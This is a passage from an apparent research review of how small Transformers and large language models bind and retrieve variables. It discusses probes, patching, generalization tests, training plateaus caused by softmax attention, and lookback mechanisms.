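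The usual test set could not have revealed the problem, because its programs were all the same length as the training programs. A tester who reported only the 99.9% would have concluded that the network dereferences variables, which was wrong for a large share of the programs.

### What the probes and patches miss

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the network executes a program line by line and keeps a table of current values. They trained a linear probe for each layer to read the values of all 26 variables from the vectors at the line breaks, with an extra category for variables not yet assigned. The best results came from layer 6, where the probe recovered 30.87% of the assigned variables' values and got the complete table right only 8.90% of the time.

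Even 8.90% overstates how well the probe recovers the table. After the first line, the table contains only one assignment. If all 16 lines count equally, a probe that recovered the table after that line and no other would score 6.25%.

The network cannot select the relevant bindings until it reaches the query on the last line, because no position can draw on later ones. When it processes q=b, its activations cannot depend on whether the query will be z or r. Whatever the network computes on the assignment lines for the queried chain, it must also compute for chains that turn out to be distractors. This conflicts with Wu and colleagues' suggestion that the network saves computation by tracking only the relevant bindings.

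A better explanation of the failed probes is that the network keeps the bindings but spreads them over the program, much as an ordinary computer spreads its memory over many locations. Each line may store its own name and value at its right-hand side, which is where the patches and subspace swaps succeeded. The probes instead tested whether a single vector at a line break held all the values.

The four-hop programs are harder to explain. The network answers them as reliably as the others, but after the second line of the chain, patching the vector at any single right-hand-side position no longer transfers the new number. The number must therefore reach the output by a route this test does not detect.

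The number could take several routes at once. If a later line reads from two earlier lines of its chain, patching only one of them doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the old number. The later lines could also hold only a reference to an earlier line, which the query resolves near the end. Changing the root digit would not change such a reference. Patching two positions together would test the first idea, and redirecting a reference in the counterfactual program would test the second.

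### Thirteen hops in twelve layers

Wu and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the network had learned a general operation. In the first, they trained another network without 26 of the 260 possible pairs of a variable and a digit, and included those pairs in the test. Its accuracy was close to the original's throughout training. The network therefore does not need to have seen k=2 to look up k and find 2. It had still seen k with other digits and 2 with other variables, so the test concerns new combinations of familiar symbols.

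The second test used longer chains. The network was trained on programs with at most four hops, but it remained highly accurate on programs with up to 13 if the answer was not on the first two lines. When the answer was on one of those lines, accuracy fell as the number of hops grew.

This is surprising because the circuit uses about one layer per hop, so layers 6 to 9 have room for four hops. At that rate, thirteen hops plus a final step to the colon would need 14 layers, but the network has 12. The paper does not explain how the network handles the longer chains, and it reports no interventions on them.

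The test programs may have been easier than they sound. The paper does not state their length, but if they had the usual 16 assignments, a 13-hop chain starting on line 3 or later would leave at most three lines for distractors, including lines 1 and 2. The network could then do well by avoiding the first two lines and choosing the last number it finds, or by picking the root of the longest chain. The cubic weighting was designed to defeat these rules, but they become useful again when one chain fills nearly the whole program. This objection would be weaker if the test programs were longer, because they could have included more distractors.

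Alternatively, the network may cover more than one hop in a layer. Pointer doubling would need only four rounds for 13 hops, though the published patching results show no sign of it. Other models do something similar but less regular. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, tested thirteen pretrained language models on assignment chains and found that, unaided, they reliably followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Training a small adapter at a single layer of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, with all the model's original weights frozen, raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

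The adapter changes each position separately, so the frozen attention heads still had to move all information between lines. Jin and colleagues measured how far along a 16-line chain a linear probe could tell which of two chains each line belonged to. The probe succeeded up to line 3 before layer 16 and on all 16 lines after layer 22, a gain of 13 lines in seven layers, including four in a single layer. The heads had begun to read from lines further and further up the chain, at most two lines away at first and seven by the end, with the distance growing gradually rather than by doubling.

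They also trained small Transformers from scratch on such programs, applying the same layers repeatedly. In 108 of 165 layer steps, the frontier advanced exactly as many lines as the attention heads reached back. This result makes 13 hops in a few layers plausible. The setup is closer to that of Wu and colleagues, but the result doesn't show that their network works this way.

The two mechanisms also pass along different information. In Qwen3-8B, each line passes along which chain it belongs to, and the root value stays in place until the last token copies it near the end of the network. In Wu and colleagues' network, the number itself moves, at least for the first hops. This is only a guess, but their network may switch to passing along chain membership for later lines. That could explain both its success on long chains and the fading signal on four-hop programs, because changing the root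 digit does not change which lines belong to the chain.

Other evidence on how many layers a hop takes is indirect. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied a similar patching method to short family stories, in which a model has to combine relations such as "son" and "sister" to work out how two people are related. Pretrained models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer, but this doesn't establish that each hop takes one layer.

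### If a variable is assigned twice

Ordinary code often reassigns variables, but the paper does not state whether its programs ever assign the same letter twice. Its grammar allows this, since any letter can appear on the left of any line. However, the paper describes a program as a graph with variables as nodes and assignments as edges, and following the edges leads to a unique number only if each variable has one assignment.

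The answer affects how to interpret the accuracy. If the generator drew the 16 left-hand letters at random from 26 and allowed repeats, 99.7% of the programs would contain at least one repeated letter, and it would be very hard to exceed 99.9% accuracy without finding the most recent assignment. If the generator never repeated a letter, each variable was assigned only once, so the network never had to choose between an old value and a new one. The experiment would then test whether the network can follow references through fixed bindings, which leaves open whether it could handle a variable that changes.

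The circuit would at least handle the sequence k=2, j=k, k=9 correctly, unlike a network that passes names back from the query. The number 2 moves forward to the k in j=k, and that position cannot attend to the later line k=9. But in the sequence k=2, k=9, j=k, both assignments to k come before j=k, and both match the name. The head would have to select the later one, and Transformers made sporadic errors on this kind of choice in the flip-flop experiments of Liu and colleagues.

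## Does the learned lookup extend to new combinations and to symbols without fixed meanings?

The network that Wu and colleagues trained could look up a variable's digit even if it had never seen that digit assigned to that variable, but it only had to repeat the digit. A lookup is more useful if other parts of the network can compute with the result, and if it works for symbols that have no usual meaning. One study of small Transformers covers the first case by having the network add the numbers it looks up, and another covers the second by giving every token a new meaning in each sequence.

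### Adding numbers that the network has to look up

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a Transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer on sequences like this one, where underscores stand for padding:

```
_ c 53 _ _ f 17 a 42 _ _ _ + c f =
```

The sequence assigns 53 to c, 17 to f and 42 to a, and the task is to compute c + f. Sums are modulo 59, so counting restarts at 0 after 58, and the answer is 70 − 59 = 11. Either operand can also be a plain number. There are 12 variables and 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, and the operands are always at positions 13 and 14.

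The trained network finds the answer in three steps:

1. In layer 1, each assigned number attends to the variable just before it and copies its name. The position of the 53 now also carries c, and the position of the 17 carries f. Meanwhile the final = attends to positions 13 and 14 and picks up the names c and f.
2. In layer 2, the = attends to the numbers that carry c or f, and copies 53 and 17.
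3. The feedforward layer turns these two numbers into 11.

The first two steps repeat the hand-built lookup for two names at once. Blending two payloads was an error when the task was to return one digit, but here the feedforward layer needs both numbers.

That layer adds by means of waves. Each neuron's input is the sum of two cosines, one for each operand, that complete a whole number of periods as the operand runs through the 59 numbers. One neuron that the paper plots completes 11 periods. An idealized version, which Exoo and colleagues use in their theory, shows how waves can add. For operands n and m, it gives each possible answer k the score

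M_k = (1/59) Σ_j e^(−2πijk/59) (e^(2πijn/59) + e^(2πijm/59))²,

where i is the imaginary unit and j runs over 59 frequencies. Expanding the square produces waves for 2n, 2m and n + m, and each cancels out over the frequencies unless k equals that number modulo 59. For 53 and 17, the answer 11 scores 2, while 47 (twice 53) and 34 (twice 17) score 1 and everything else scores 0. No table of sums is involved, so the formula also works for pairs that never occurred in training.

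Exoo and colleagues checked that plain and looked-up numbers go through the same addition. The vectors entering the feedforward layer were nearly identical for 3 + 4 and for a sum of variables holding 3 and 4. They also isolated the addition circuit by giving the feedforward layer the vectors for every pair of numbers directly, without matching names. The layer added 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs correctly. Their evidence for the matching step comes from attention patterns and weights, which show that each name scores highest against itself. An interchange intervention that changed the name attached to 53 from c to a would test this step more directly, but the paper doesn't include one.

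### How the two skills come together

The network first learned to add plain numbers, by about step 5,000. Its accuracy on sums with variables then rose sharply between steps 5,300 and 5,400. Before this rise, the = token attended only to operands that were plain numbers. Afterwards it attended to both operand positions, and each variable name matched itself much more clearly.

A theorem about a simplified model explains how addition could help the lookup develop. Once a network can add, attending more to the correct assigned number makes the correct answer more likely, so the gradient strengthens the match between a name at the = sign and the same name beside a number. A single gradient step can do this for all variables if there are many more numbers and positions than variables. The trained network has 16 positions for 12 variables, so it hardly meets that condition.

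Exoo and colleagues removed about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form. When they removed 1 + 3, for example, they also removed c + 3 with c = 1. They also kept certain variables from appearing on one side of the sum during training. The trained network scored 99.4% on the held-out sums and 99.6% on sums with variables in the held-out positions.

The network took longest to learn names in the positions they were barred from during training. Until step 14,500 it failed completely when b was the second operand, because the = token attended too weakly to b in layer 1 and so did not find its number in layer 2. The problem was gone by step 16,000. (The paper lists b as barred from the first position in its description of the data, but from the second in its analysis of training.) In another run, the network had trouble with k as the first operand. So for thousands of steps, the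 lookup worked for most names but did not treat all names alike.

In other training runs, which varied the data, networks needed about 25% of all number pairs, or roughly 870, to generalize to new sums of plain numbers. They also needed to train on about one sum of two variables for every five sums of plain numbers, because learning to add plain numbers was not enough for them to add variables.

### What success on new combinations rules out

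If a network succeeds on new combinations of familiar parts, it must do more than recall whole combinations. For example, a network that had only memorized sums could not answer 1 + 3 without having seen it in some form. How much more than recall the network must do depends on how much the new combinations differ from those it has seen.

The barred positions are a fairly weak test by this standard, because b + 14 has the same answer as 14 + b. Layer 2 passes on two numbers without marking which came first, so once the = attends to b in its new place, the rest of the circuit works as before. Subtraction would be a harder test because order matters.

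*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such equivalences can be. The researchers trained small Transformers to apply a series of functions to a string, such as sorting its letters and then keeping only the vowels, and to output only the final result. Accuracy was 70% when every test series had an equivalent in the training data, meaning a series that computes the same function, and 4% when none did. When the functions were random letter substitutions, with every series computing a different function, accuracy on unseen series was exactly zero. The researchers conclude that a combination should count as unseen only if it computes a new function.

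The sums left out of training in *Assign and Add* are more convincing evidence. The paper does not state whether removing 1 + 3 also removed 3 + 1. If it removed ordered pairs independently, about 70% of the missing sums still appeared in training with their numbers swapped. But a model that relied only on those swapped sums would get about 70% of the missing sums right, and the actual accuracy was 99.4%.

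Swapping equivalent pieces cannot explain the result either. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as replacing one fragment of an input with another that gave the same results in the same contexts. If c + 5 with c = 1 has the same answer as 1 + 5, a learner could treat that c as a 1 elsewhere too. In experiments with random function tables, Transformers did no better than chance on inputs that could not be linked to a training example by a series of such swaps. A swap could turn c + 3 into 1 + 3, but Exoo and colleagues had removed both from the training data. The network must have learned a regularity of addition itself, which the waves provide.

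Held-out combinations can't expose a rule that works in every sequence of the same format, though, just as unseen pairs did not expose the first-line rule. In *Assign and Add*, the model finds the operands at the = partly by their fixed positions, and it finds each number's variable name by attending one place back. When Exoo and colleagues checked this preference for the previous position, they left out the position two places back, because no variable can appear there in their format. If the assignment were written c = 53, with an equals sign, the name would be two places back. The head was not trained to attend there, and no test sequence required it to.

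### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

In *Assign and Add*, 17 always means 17, so the network can build its waves into the vector for that token. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this possibility by having tokens stand for the elements of groups. A group is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set. One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse. The numbers 0, 1 and 2 form a group under addition modulo 3. If a sequence writes them as k, p and t, the full table is:

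| | k | p | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k** | k | p | t |
| **p** | p | t | k |
| **t** | t | k | p |

The network is given only individual facts from the table, such as pp=t, and has to complete others, such as pt=. In the next sequence, the same three tokens may stand for other elements or belong to different groups, so a token's own vector contains no information about its value.

The main model has four layers with eight heads each and was trained on sequences of 200 facts written with 16 variable tokens. The groups have up to ten elements and include the symmetries of the triangle, square and pentagon, in which ab and ba can differ. Most queries in long sequences repeat an earlier fact, so Todd and colleagues also tested products that had not appeared in either order. The model got 99.4% of these right at its best checkpoint, and it was nearly perfect on eight-element groups left out of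 training.

Several rules can often solve the same query. To tell the rules apart, Todd and colleagues built a separate test set for each one. When the rule under test was not copying, they excluded queries whose answers the model could copy from an earlier fact or its reverse.

| Rule | Example | Accuracy with 50 facts | With 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | pt=k appeared earlier | 100% | 100% |
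| Copy the reversed fact | tp=k suggests pt=k | 98% | 99% |
| Recognize the identity | kt=t shows that k is the identity, so kp=p | 99% | 98% |
| Cancel used answers | pk=p and pp=t leave only k for pt | 97% | 76% |
| Chain facts by associativity | If t=ab, work out pa, then (pa)b | 60% | 40% |

Cancellation works because each element occurs exactly once in every row and column of a group's table. The drop at 200 facts may reflect the training data. In sequences of that length, the model can copy the answer to about 90% of queries, so it gets little practice at working answers out.

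### Isolating the mechanisms

To locate copying, Todd and colleagues took each head's output from a sequence where copying works and patched it into one where it doesn't. Patching one head in the last layer raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head copies reversed facts, even in groups where order matters. In tests with reversed facts from the symmetry groups, the token it promoted most was the one it attended to most in 97% of cases, but was correct in only 32.5%. Copying a reversed fact is therefore a statistical shortcut within an otherwise rule-like solution, and other mechanisms have to correct it.

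Identity recognition promotes both tokens in the query as answers and suppresses whichever one earlier facts show to be the identity. Todd and colleagues found a direction in the last layer's attention output that separates identity queries from others. Pushing activations in that direction on non-identity queries made the model answer with one of the two query tokens 99.2% of the time, with almost no preference between them. When they also inserted a false fact suggesting that the first token was the identity, the model chose the second 96.1% of the time.

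For cancellation, the researchers looked for one subspace that holds the group's members and another that holds the answers already used. They trained each subspace so that swapping its contents between two sequences would produce the answer expected from combining one sequence's members with the other's used answers. Swaps in the first subspace produced the expected answer in 99.8% of cases. Swaps in the second worked almost as well, but only when identity queries were excluded. With those included, success levelled off at about 75%, which supports the view that the model handles the identity separately.

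These rules don't account for all of the model's accuracy. Averaged over sequences of different lengths, the model solved 87.3% of the queries that rule out copying, while identity recognition, cancellation and associativity could solve 84.7%. Associativity contributes 16.9 points of that 84.7%, but the model was only about 60% accurate on it, so a more realistic estimate leaves about nine points unexplained.

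The solution differs greatly from the waves in *Assign and Add*, although some of the underlying mathematics is the same, since a cyclic group of ten elements is addition modulo 10. When tokens keep their meanings, a network can store the structure of the numbers in their vectors, but without fixed meanings, the model compares which tokens occur together and rules out answers. The network in *Assign and Add* combines the two approaches by matching variables by name and adding numbers through their fixed vectors.

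Rules of this kind can carry over to other structures. In a quasigroup, each element occurs once in every row and column of the operation table, but the operation need not be associative. The model got at most 50% of new quasigroup products right, but 100% of those that cancellation could solve. Accuracy was near zero in a magma, which is a set with an arbitrary operation, but no rule would determine an unseen product there.

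### New names, chains and scale

Both models saw all their tokens during training, so neither study tests a completely new name. The theorem by Boix-Adserà and colleagues does cover new names, and Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, refine its condition on the diversity of names for a similarly simplified model. Two training programs can look alike just because they share a name. If each program uses two letters drawn at random from 26, about 15% of pairs share at least one. Guan and Bradic show that the damage from such overlaps depends on which programs they connect as well as on how many there are.

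A model may treat even familiar tokens differently depending on how they were used in training. Todd and colleagues never let one token stand for the identity during training. A probe for whether the model had excluded that token as an answer was 77% accurate, compared with 81% to 87% for the other tokens.

Chains of references are also missing. In *Assign and Add*, every variable holds a number, never another variable. If each hop took one layer, the model's two layers would have no room for a second hop. The algebra model did worst on the associativity tests, where it had to combine several facts. The task in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) is more like a program because it links assignments through group operations. Neither of the two main studies includes scope, where the same name refers to different things in different parts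 of a program. In the algebra task, a token keeps its meaning until the sequence ends.

On the algebra task at least, accuracy rose with model size. The model got 13.3% of new products right with 128-dimensional vectors, 61.3% with 256 dimensions, and 96.9% with 512. These models are still tiny and were trained only on their own tasks. The algebra model also never had to override a symbol's usual meaning, unlike a large language model when a user redefines a familiar symbol.

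## Why are shortcuts learned first, and what moves training past them?

The small networks described so far learned something easier before they learned to look up variables. Wu and colleagues' network answered from the first lines of the program for thousands of training steps, and the network in *Assign and Add* could add plain numbers before it could add variables. In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Jiangrui Zhao and Xiaoting Du explain this order as a competition between training signals. Frequent surface patterns, such as the semicolon that ends a line of code, dominate the early updates. Attention concentrates on these tokens, and the training signal for the distant token that holds the answer shrinks almost to nothing. Zhao and Du call this effect *gradient starvation*, a term from earlier work on neural networks.

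### Why frequent patterns come first

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how steeply the loss changes with that weight. Zhao and Du approximate the loss near a minimum as a bowl:

loss ≈ constant + ½ Σ λ_k e_k²

Here e_k is the remaining error in direction k, and λ_k is the curvature of the bowl in that direction. The gradient in direction k is λ_k e_k. Suppose a syntactic direction has curvature 100, a semantic one has curvature 1, and both have the same error. With a step size of 0.01, one step removes all of the syntactic error but only 1% of the semantic error, which takes 69 steps to halve.

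The argument assumes both this difference in curvature and errors of similar size. As evidence, Zhao and Du shifted Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a language model for code, by the same small amount in each kind of direction. The loss rose by about 1.4 in syntactic directions and by less than 0.2 in semantic ones. But they tested a model that had finished training, while the assumption is about the start of training.

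The bowl model explains why syntax is learned first, but not why that would delay learning semantics. The bowl's directions are independent, so a large syntactic error doesn't reduce the semantic gradient. The bowl model therefore predicts slow, smooth progress on semantics instead of a plateau followed by a jump.

### How softmax weakens the signal

The suppression comes from the softmax. Let s_i be a head's score for token i, A_i the resulting attention weight, and D_i the derivative of the loss with respect to A_i. Raising one score raises that token's weight at the expense of all the others:

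```
dA_i/ds_i = A_i (1 − A_i)
dA_k/ds_i = −A_i A_k             for every other token k

dL/ds_i   = A_i ( D_i − sum over k of A_k D_k )
```

The last line follows from the chain rule. Its bracket compares token i with the average of what the head currently attends to. The factor in front, A_i, is the attention token i already receives, so even a very useful token produces a small gradient if the head barely attends to it. If every D is at most C in size, the gradient is at most 2C × A_i in size.

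When one syntactic token dominates, the weight on the correct token is roughly exp(−gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. With only two tokens, the gradient is exactly A(1 − A) times the difference between their D's:

| Score gap | Weight on the correct token | Gradient compared with a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 12% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.0045% | 0.018% |

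The gradient on the syntactic token's score is equally small, with the opposite sign, so the head is stuck rather than pulled further toward syntax. The result applies to one head at one position, and another head whose attention has not settled can still learn.

### Removing the syntax

Zhao and Du tested their account on small Transformers that learned programs such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`. When they blocked the gradients to the syntax tokens' embeddings (their input vectors), the network learned to retrieve variables sooner. Removing the syntax tokens also ended the plateau much earlier. Adding random noise to the variable tokens' gradients prolonged the plateau.

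These results fit the account, but two of them would also fit other explanations. Almost any theory would predict that noise in the variables' gradients should slow the learning of variables. Removing syntax makes the programs shorter, and shorter inputs can shorten a plateau by themselves. Blocking the gradients is the most specific test, but the attention weights could still favor syntax tokens, and all the runs used the same random seed.

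The measured gradients support only half of the account. Early in training, the gradients for variable tokens were about as large as those for syntax tokens, whereas the curvature argument would lead us to expect them to be far smaller. They then surged as the loss fell, as we would expect from the softmax argument when a stuck attention head starts to learn.

Zhao and Du also examined Pythia, a family of language models with public copies from many stages of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, they tracked how closely attention lined up with the link from a variable's use to its source. This alignment began near zero, spiked at step 5,000, fell back, and rose steadily from step 20,000. However, the paper's main text defines alignment by the gradient, while its appendix defines it by the weights. A high value would mean that the model is currently learning the link if alignment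 is defined by the gradient, but that it has already learned the link if alignment is defined by the weights.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, attention followed chains of English sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo" by step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint Zhao and Du examined. The same pattern developed later and less fully on chains of assignments. Zhao and Du attribute the delay to the stronger syntax of code and the smaller amount of code in the training data, but their comparison cannot separate the two causes.

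### Plateaus without a dominant token

A token's gradient is small whenever its attention weight is small, even if no other token has a large weight. Attention in a new Transformer is typically close to uniform. If a head attends equally to 512 tokens, each gets 0.2% of the weight, which is less than a token would get if there were only one other token and its attention score were 5 higher.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this alone can cause a plateau. In the paper's simplest task, the target depends only on the last of T random vectors of dimension d. The model has to learn where to attend and what to compute from that vector. At first it spreads its attention evenly, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/T of the mixture and the model learns the computation slowly. Until it has learned some of the computation, attending to the right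 place hardly lowers the loss. After that, progress on either one helps the model learn the other faster.

The plateau's length is roughly proportional to T√d, and repeating the relevant vector B times in the input makes the plateau B times shorter. In ordinary two-layer Transformers, its length grew roughly as T^0.8. If the same scaling held for Zhao and Du's programs, cutting each assignment from five tokens to two would about halve the plateau, even without any competition from syntax.

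Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues had already blamed small softmax gradients in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023), but for a different reason. Their image Transformers had to classify one of two pictures of clothing, chosen by whether two digits matched. The networks soon learned to classify clothing but picked the picture at random. Attention went mostly to the clothing and was spread thinly and evenly over the digits.

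Seven of ten runs solved the task, after an average of 207 epochs (passes through the data). When Hoffmann and colleagues made attention sharper by lowering the softmax temperature, all ten runs solved it, after an average of 67 epochs. This is hard to reconcile with saturation as the main cause, because sharpening widens every gap between scores. Every run they extended to 3,000 epochs also succeeded.

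A plateau can occur even without a softmax. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) trained a one-layer Transformer with linear attention to add neighboring numbers in a list. During the plateau, the model reliably got only the first output right, which is a copy of the first input. Multiplying the attention to the correct positions by ten shortened the plateau, and halving it lengthened the plateau. Starting with the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run removed the plateau, but starting with the feedforward layer from a finished run made little difference.

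Given these results, the search for the right position is more likely to be the general cause of the delay. A dominant syntax token can make that search harder, but a plateau can occur without one.

### Steering attention in large models

Zhao and Du also used their account to improve trained models. They masked one use of a variable in real code, as in `return a + ___`, and had the model fill in the name. During training, they penalized eight attention heads unless each variable's use attended to its definition clearly more than to other tokens. They chose the heads that already showed this pattern most strongly, and also tested the effect of disabling those heads.

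| Model and language | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Steered fine-tuning | Without the 8 binding heads | Without 8 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.362 | 0.265 | 0.295 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.344 | 0.271 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.884 | 0.821 | 0.862 |

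Steering more than doubles the gain from ordinary fine-tuning in every row, but that gain is small. For Llama on Python, steering beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.9 percentage points. A comparison method that sharpened attention without directing it anywhere scored 0.351, so directing attention accounts for about one point of that advantage. The scores have no error bars, and on a test of 1,000 examples, each would have a standard error of about 1.5 points.

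Even that point may not come from steering. The steered training also weighted variable names five times as heavily as other tokens in the loss, which should help a model fill in variable names regardless of where it attends. And it labeled the first occurrence of each name as the definition, so after x=1 and x=2, the label would direct attention to the outdated assignment.

The removal test gives somewhat better evidence. In all four rows, disabling the binding heads lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 4.1 points more than disabling random heads. These heads help, but without them Llama keeps 79% of its original accuracy on Python, and Qwen keeps 96%. Other heads may perform the same function, or the model may often predict the name from the surrounding code. The correct answer is also a name rather than a value, so success doesn't require dereferencing.

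Because both models had already finished their original training, the experiment shows only that directing attention may improve such a model slightly, not whether syntax delayed the learning of variables.

### How the training data select a mechanism

Each example that a shortcut solves provides a weaker signal for learning a lookup. If the network gives the correct answer probability p, the gradient on that answer's output score has size 1 − p. When the network guesses evenly among ten digits, the gradient has size 0.9. Once a shortcut raises p to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.1. Wu and colleagues found signs of this effect in copies of their network saved during training. The lookup developed more slowly on programs with the answer on line 2, where a rule learned early often worked, than on programs with later answers.

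*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of the induction heads task where a shortcut gets every training example right. A special trigger token appears twice, and the answer is the token after its first appearance. In training, ℓ filler tokens come before the first trigger and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger, so the answer is always at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger at 2ℓ + 3. A network can find the answer by matching the trigger, or it can use the shortcut of learning which answer position goes with each position of the second trigger (from 9 look at 5, from 11 look at 6).

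Each value of ℓ strengthens only its own pair of positions, whereas every example strengthens the matching of triggers. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance by

R = max(q_ℓ / ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ / ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with filler length ℓ. If all sequences have the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is 0.27. They prove that a simplified one-layer model learns to match triggers when R is below a threshold, and that it fails on some sequences with unequal gaps when R is too high. The threshold falls as the number of different triggers grows, because the model has to learn a separate match for each. Three-layer Transformers with ordinary training showed the same trend, though less sharply.

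Wu and colleagues' network could rely on line 1 being a fixed distance away. Kawata and colleagues' result suggests that training the network on programs of varying length would have weakened its first-line rule.

Changing the kind of data can have a similar effect. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) trained a Transformer on lists of colored shapes, such as red circle and green triangle, each followed by a second list that paired each shape with an item. Given a color, the network had to name the item. After text-only training, it was perfect on lists of up to eight objects but only 37.2% accurate on longer ones. Interchange interventions showed that it relied on position. For example, it matched red to circle because both were in the first pair, then named the circle's item. Unlike the first-line rule, this rule is correct for lists of any length, but training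 never required the network to represent a ninth pair.

Buzeta and colleagues then replaced the first list with pictures, and later mixed pictures and text, still with at most eight objects. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, and the network matched colors and shapes instead of positions. The researchers suggest that pictures caused the shift because a shape can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location doesn't help the network.

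Pictures also take up many more token positions than short lists. To test whether this explained the improvement, the researchers spread out the text with filler tokens that the network could not attend to. Without any pictures, this raised accuracy to 57.5%, almost two thirds of the gain, but the network still relied mainly on position. Pictures and filler together raised accuracy to 83.6%. Varied positions alone can produce much of the accuracy gain, but the network's mechanism changed when pictures were added.

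In three generations of Qwen models, the versions with vision also relied more on content relative to position than the text-only versions did. In Qwen 3, the ratio was 2.46 with vision and 1.82 without. However, these are finished commercial models, and the versions may differ in more than their exposure to images.

*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest match between what a task demands and what a network learns. Its two-layer networks read a series of entries, each with a symbol, one of two registers, and an instruction to store or ignore the symbol. For every entry, the network outputs whether the symbol matches the one last stored in that register. This amounts to looking up a variable that the program keeps reassigning.

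When any symbol could go into either register, the networks learned two operations, which the researchers call *gating* after models of human working memory. Keys controlled which entries were available, and queries selected the register. Replacing a stored entry's keys with those of an ignored entry made the network stop attending to the stored entry, and changing the register in the query made the network read from the other register.

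Soni and colleagues then made each operation unnecessary in turn. When each register had its own symbols and the ignored symbols came from a third set, the networks solved the task perfectly without learning either operation. The networks learned when to store a symbol and when to ignore it if the ignored symbols came from the registers' own sets, but they did not learn to select a register.

Networks trained on the full task were 99.7% accurate on new pairs of registers and symbols, compared with 88.6% and 77.2% for those trained on the two easier versions. The smaller number of symbols paired with each register in the easier versions doesn't explain this gap, because networks trained on the full task still scored 95.3% when the researchers held out 60% of its symbols.

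Even training on the full task did not always produce a clean solution. Of 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, five reached 100% accuracy and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Some of the imperfect networks scored as low as 49% on the patching tests for gating.

Longer training could move Hoffmann and colleagues' networks past random picking because picking at random left about half the answers wrong. The networks on Soni and colleagues' easiest task had no errors left to correct, so more of the same data would have done little to make them learn gating.

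### Does a sudden rise mean a sudden change?

In many of the networks that Soni and colleagues trained, the loss fell steeply just as the patching tests began to succeed. But Gopalani and Hu found that attention to the correct positions rose gradually while the loss was still almost flat. In Wu and colleagues' network, even patches along the one-hop route reached high success rates only well after accuracy was high, so the network was still changing after accuracy jumped.

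Accuracy can make gradual progress look abrupt, because a correct answer counts only once it becomes the model's most likely output. The effect is stronger for chains, where every hop must succeed. If each hop succeeds independently 60% of the time, a four-hop query succeeds 13% of the time, and raising the rate per hop to 90% brings that to 66%.

Measurement explains only part of the jump, however. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the loss itself drop suddenly, and the feedback that Zucchet and colleagues describe accelerates learning. A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a mechanism has begun to determine the answers, but the mechanism may have started forming much earlier.

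## How do large language models retrieve a value bound to a name?

Most research on binding in large language models uses short stories and lists of facts rather than programs. To read "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to associate blue with the cup and green with the bowl. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models do this by tagging an entity and its attribute with vectors called *binding IDs*, as recounted in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The evidence came from interchange interventions. If binding IDs hold the pairs together, swapping the IDs of cup and bowl should make the model call the cup green, even though the text is unchanged.

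A year later, Qin Dai and colleagues found a more specific code, an *ordering ID*, which records whether an item was the first, second or later of its kind. They located it in a small subspace of the entities' activations. Patching an activation along this subspace made the model pair the entity with a different attribute. Cup and blue are each the first of their kind, so the ordering ID "first" can link them.

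The hand-built lookup compared names directly. With ordering IDs, a model has to turn the name in the question into a number and then use that number to find the value.

### From a name to a number to a value

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this route through Llama-3-70B. Their stories have two characters, and a shortened one might read:

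```
Bob fills a jar with beer. Carla fills a cup with coffee.
What does Carla believe the cup contains?
```

The question is about belief because the researchers wanted to know how models track what each character knows. The containers in the full stories are opaque, and the correct answer is "unknown" if the question is about a container the character knows nothing about.

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a *lookback*. The model copies one reference to two places. One copy is the address, stored beside a payload that may be useful later. The other copy is the pointer, which goes to the token that needs the payload. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and fetches the payload. For the question about Carla, it works like this:

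1. The model gives every character, container and drink an ordering ID. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container, and coffee is the second drink.
2. It copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is the ID "second drink".
3. The names in the question lead back to their earlier occurrences, and the model copies the IDs it finds there to the last token of the prompt. They form the pointer.
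4. Attention at the last token matches this pointer to the address and fetches "second drink".
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the ordering ID at the position of "coffee", and this time the payload is the word.

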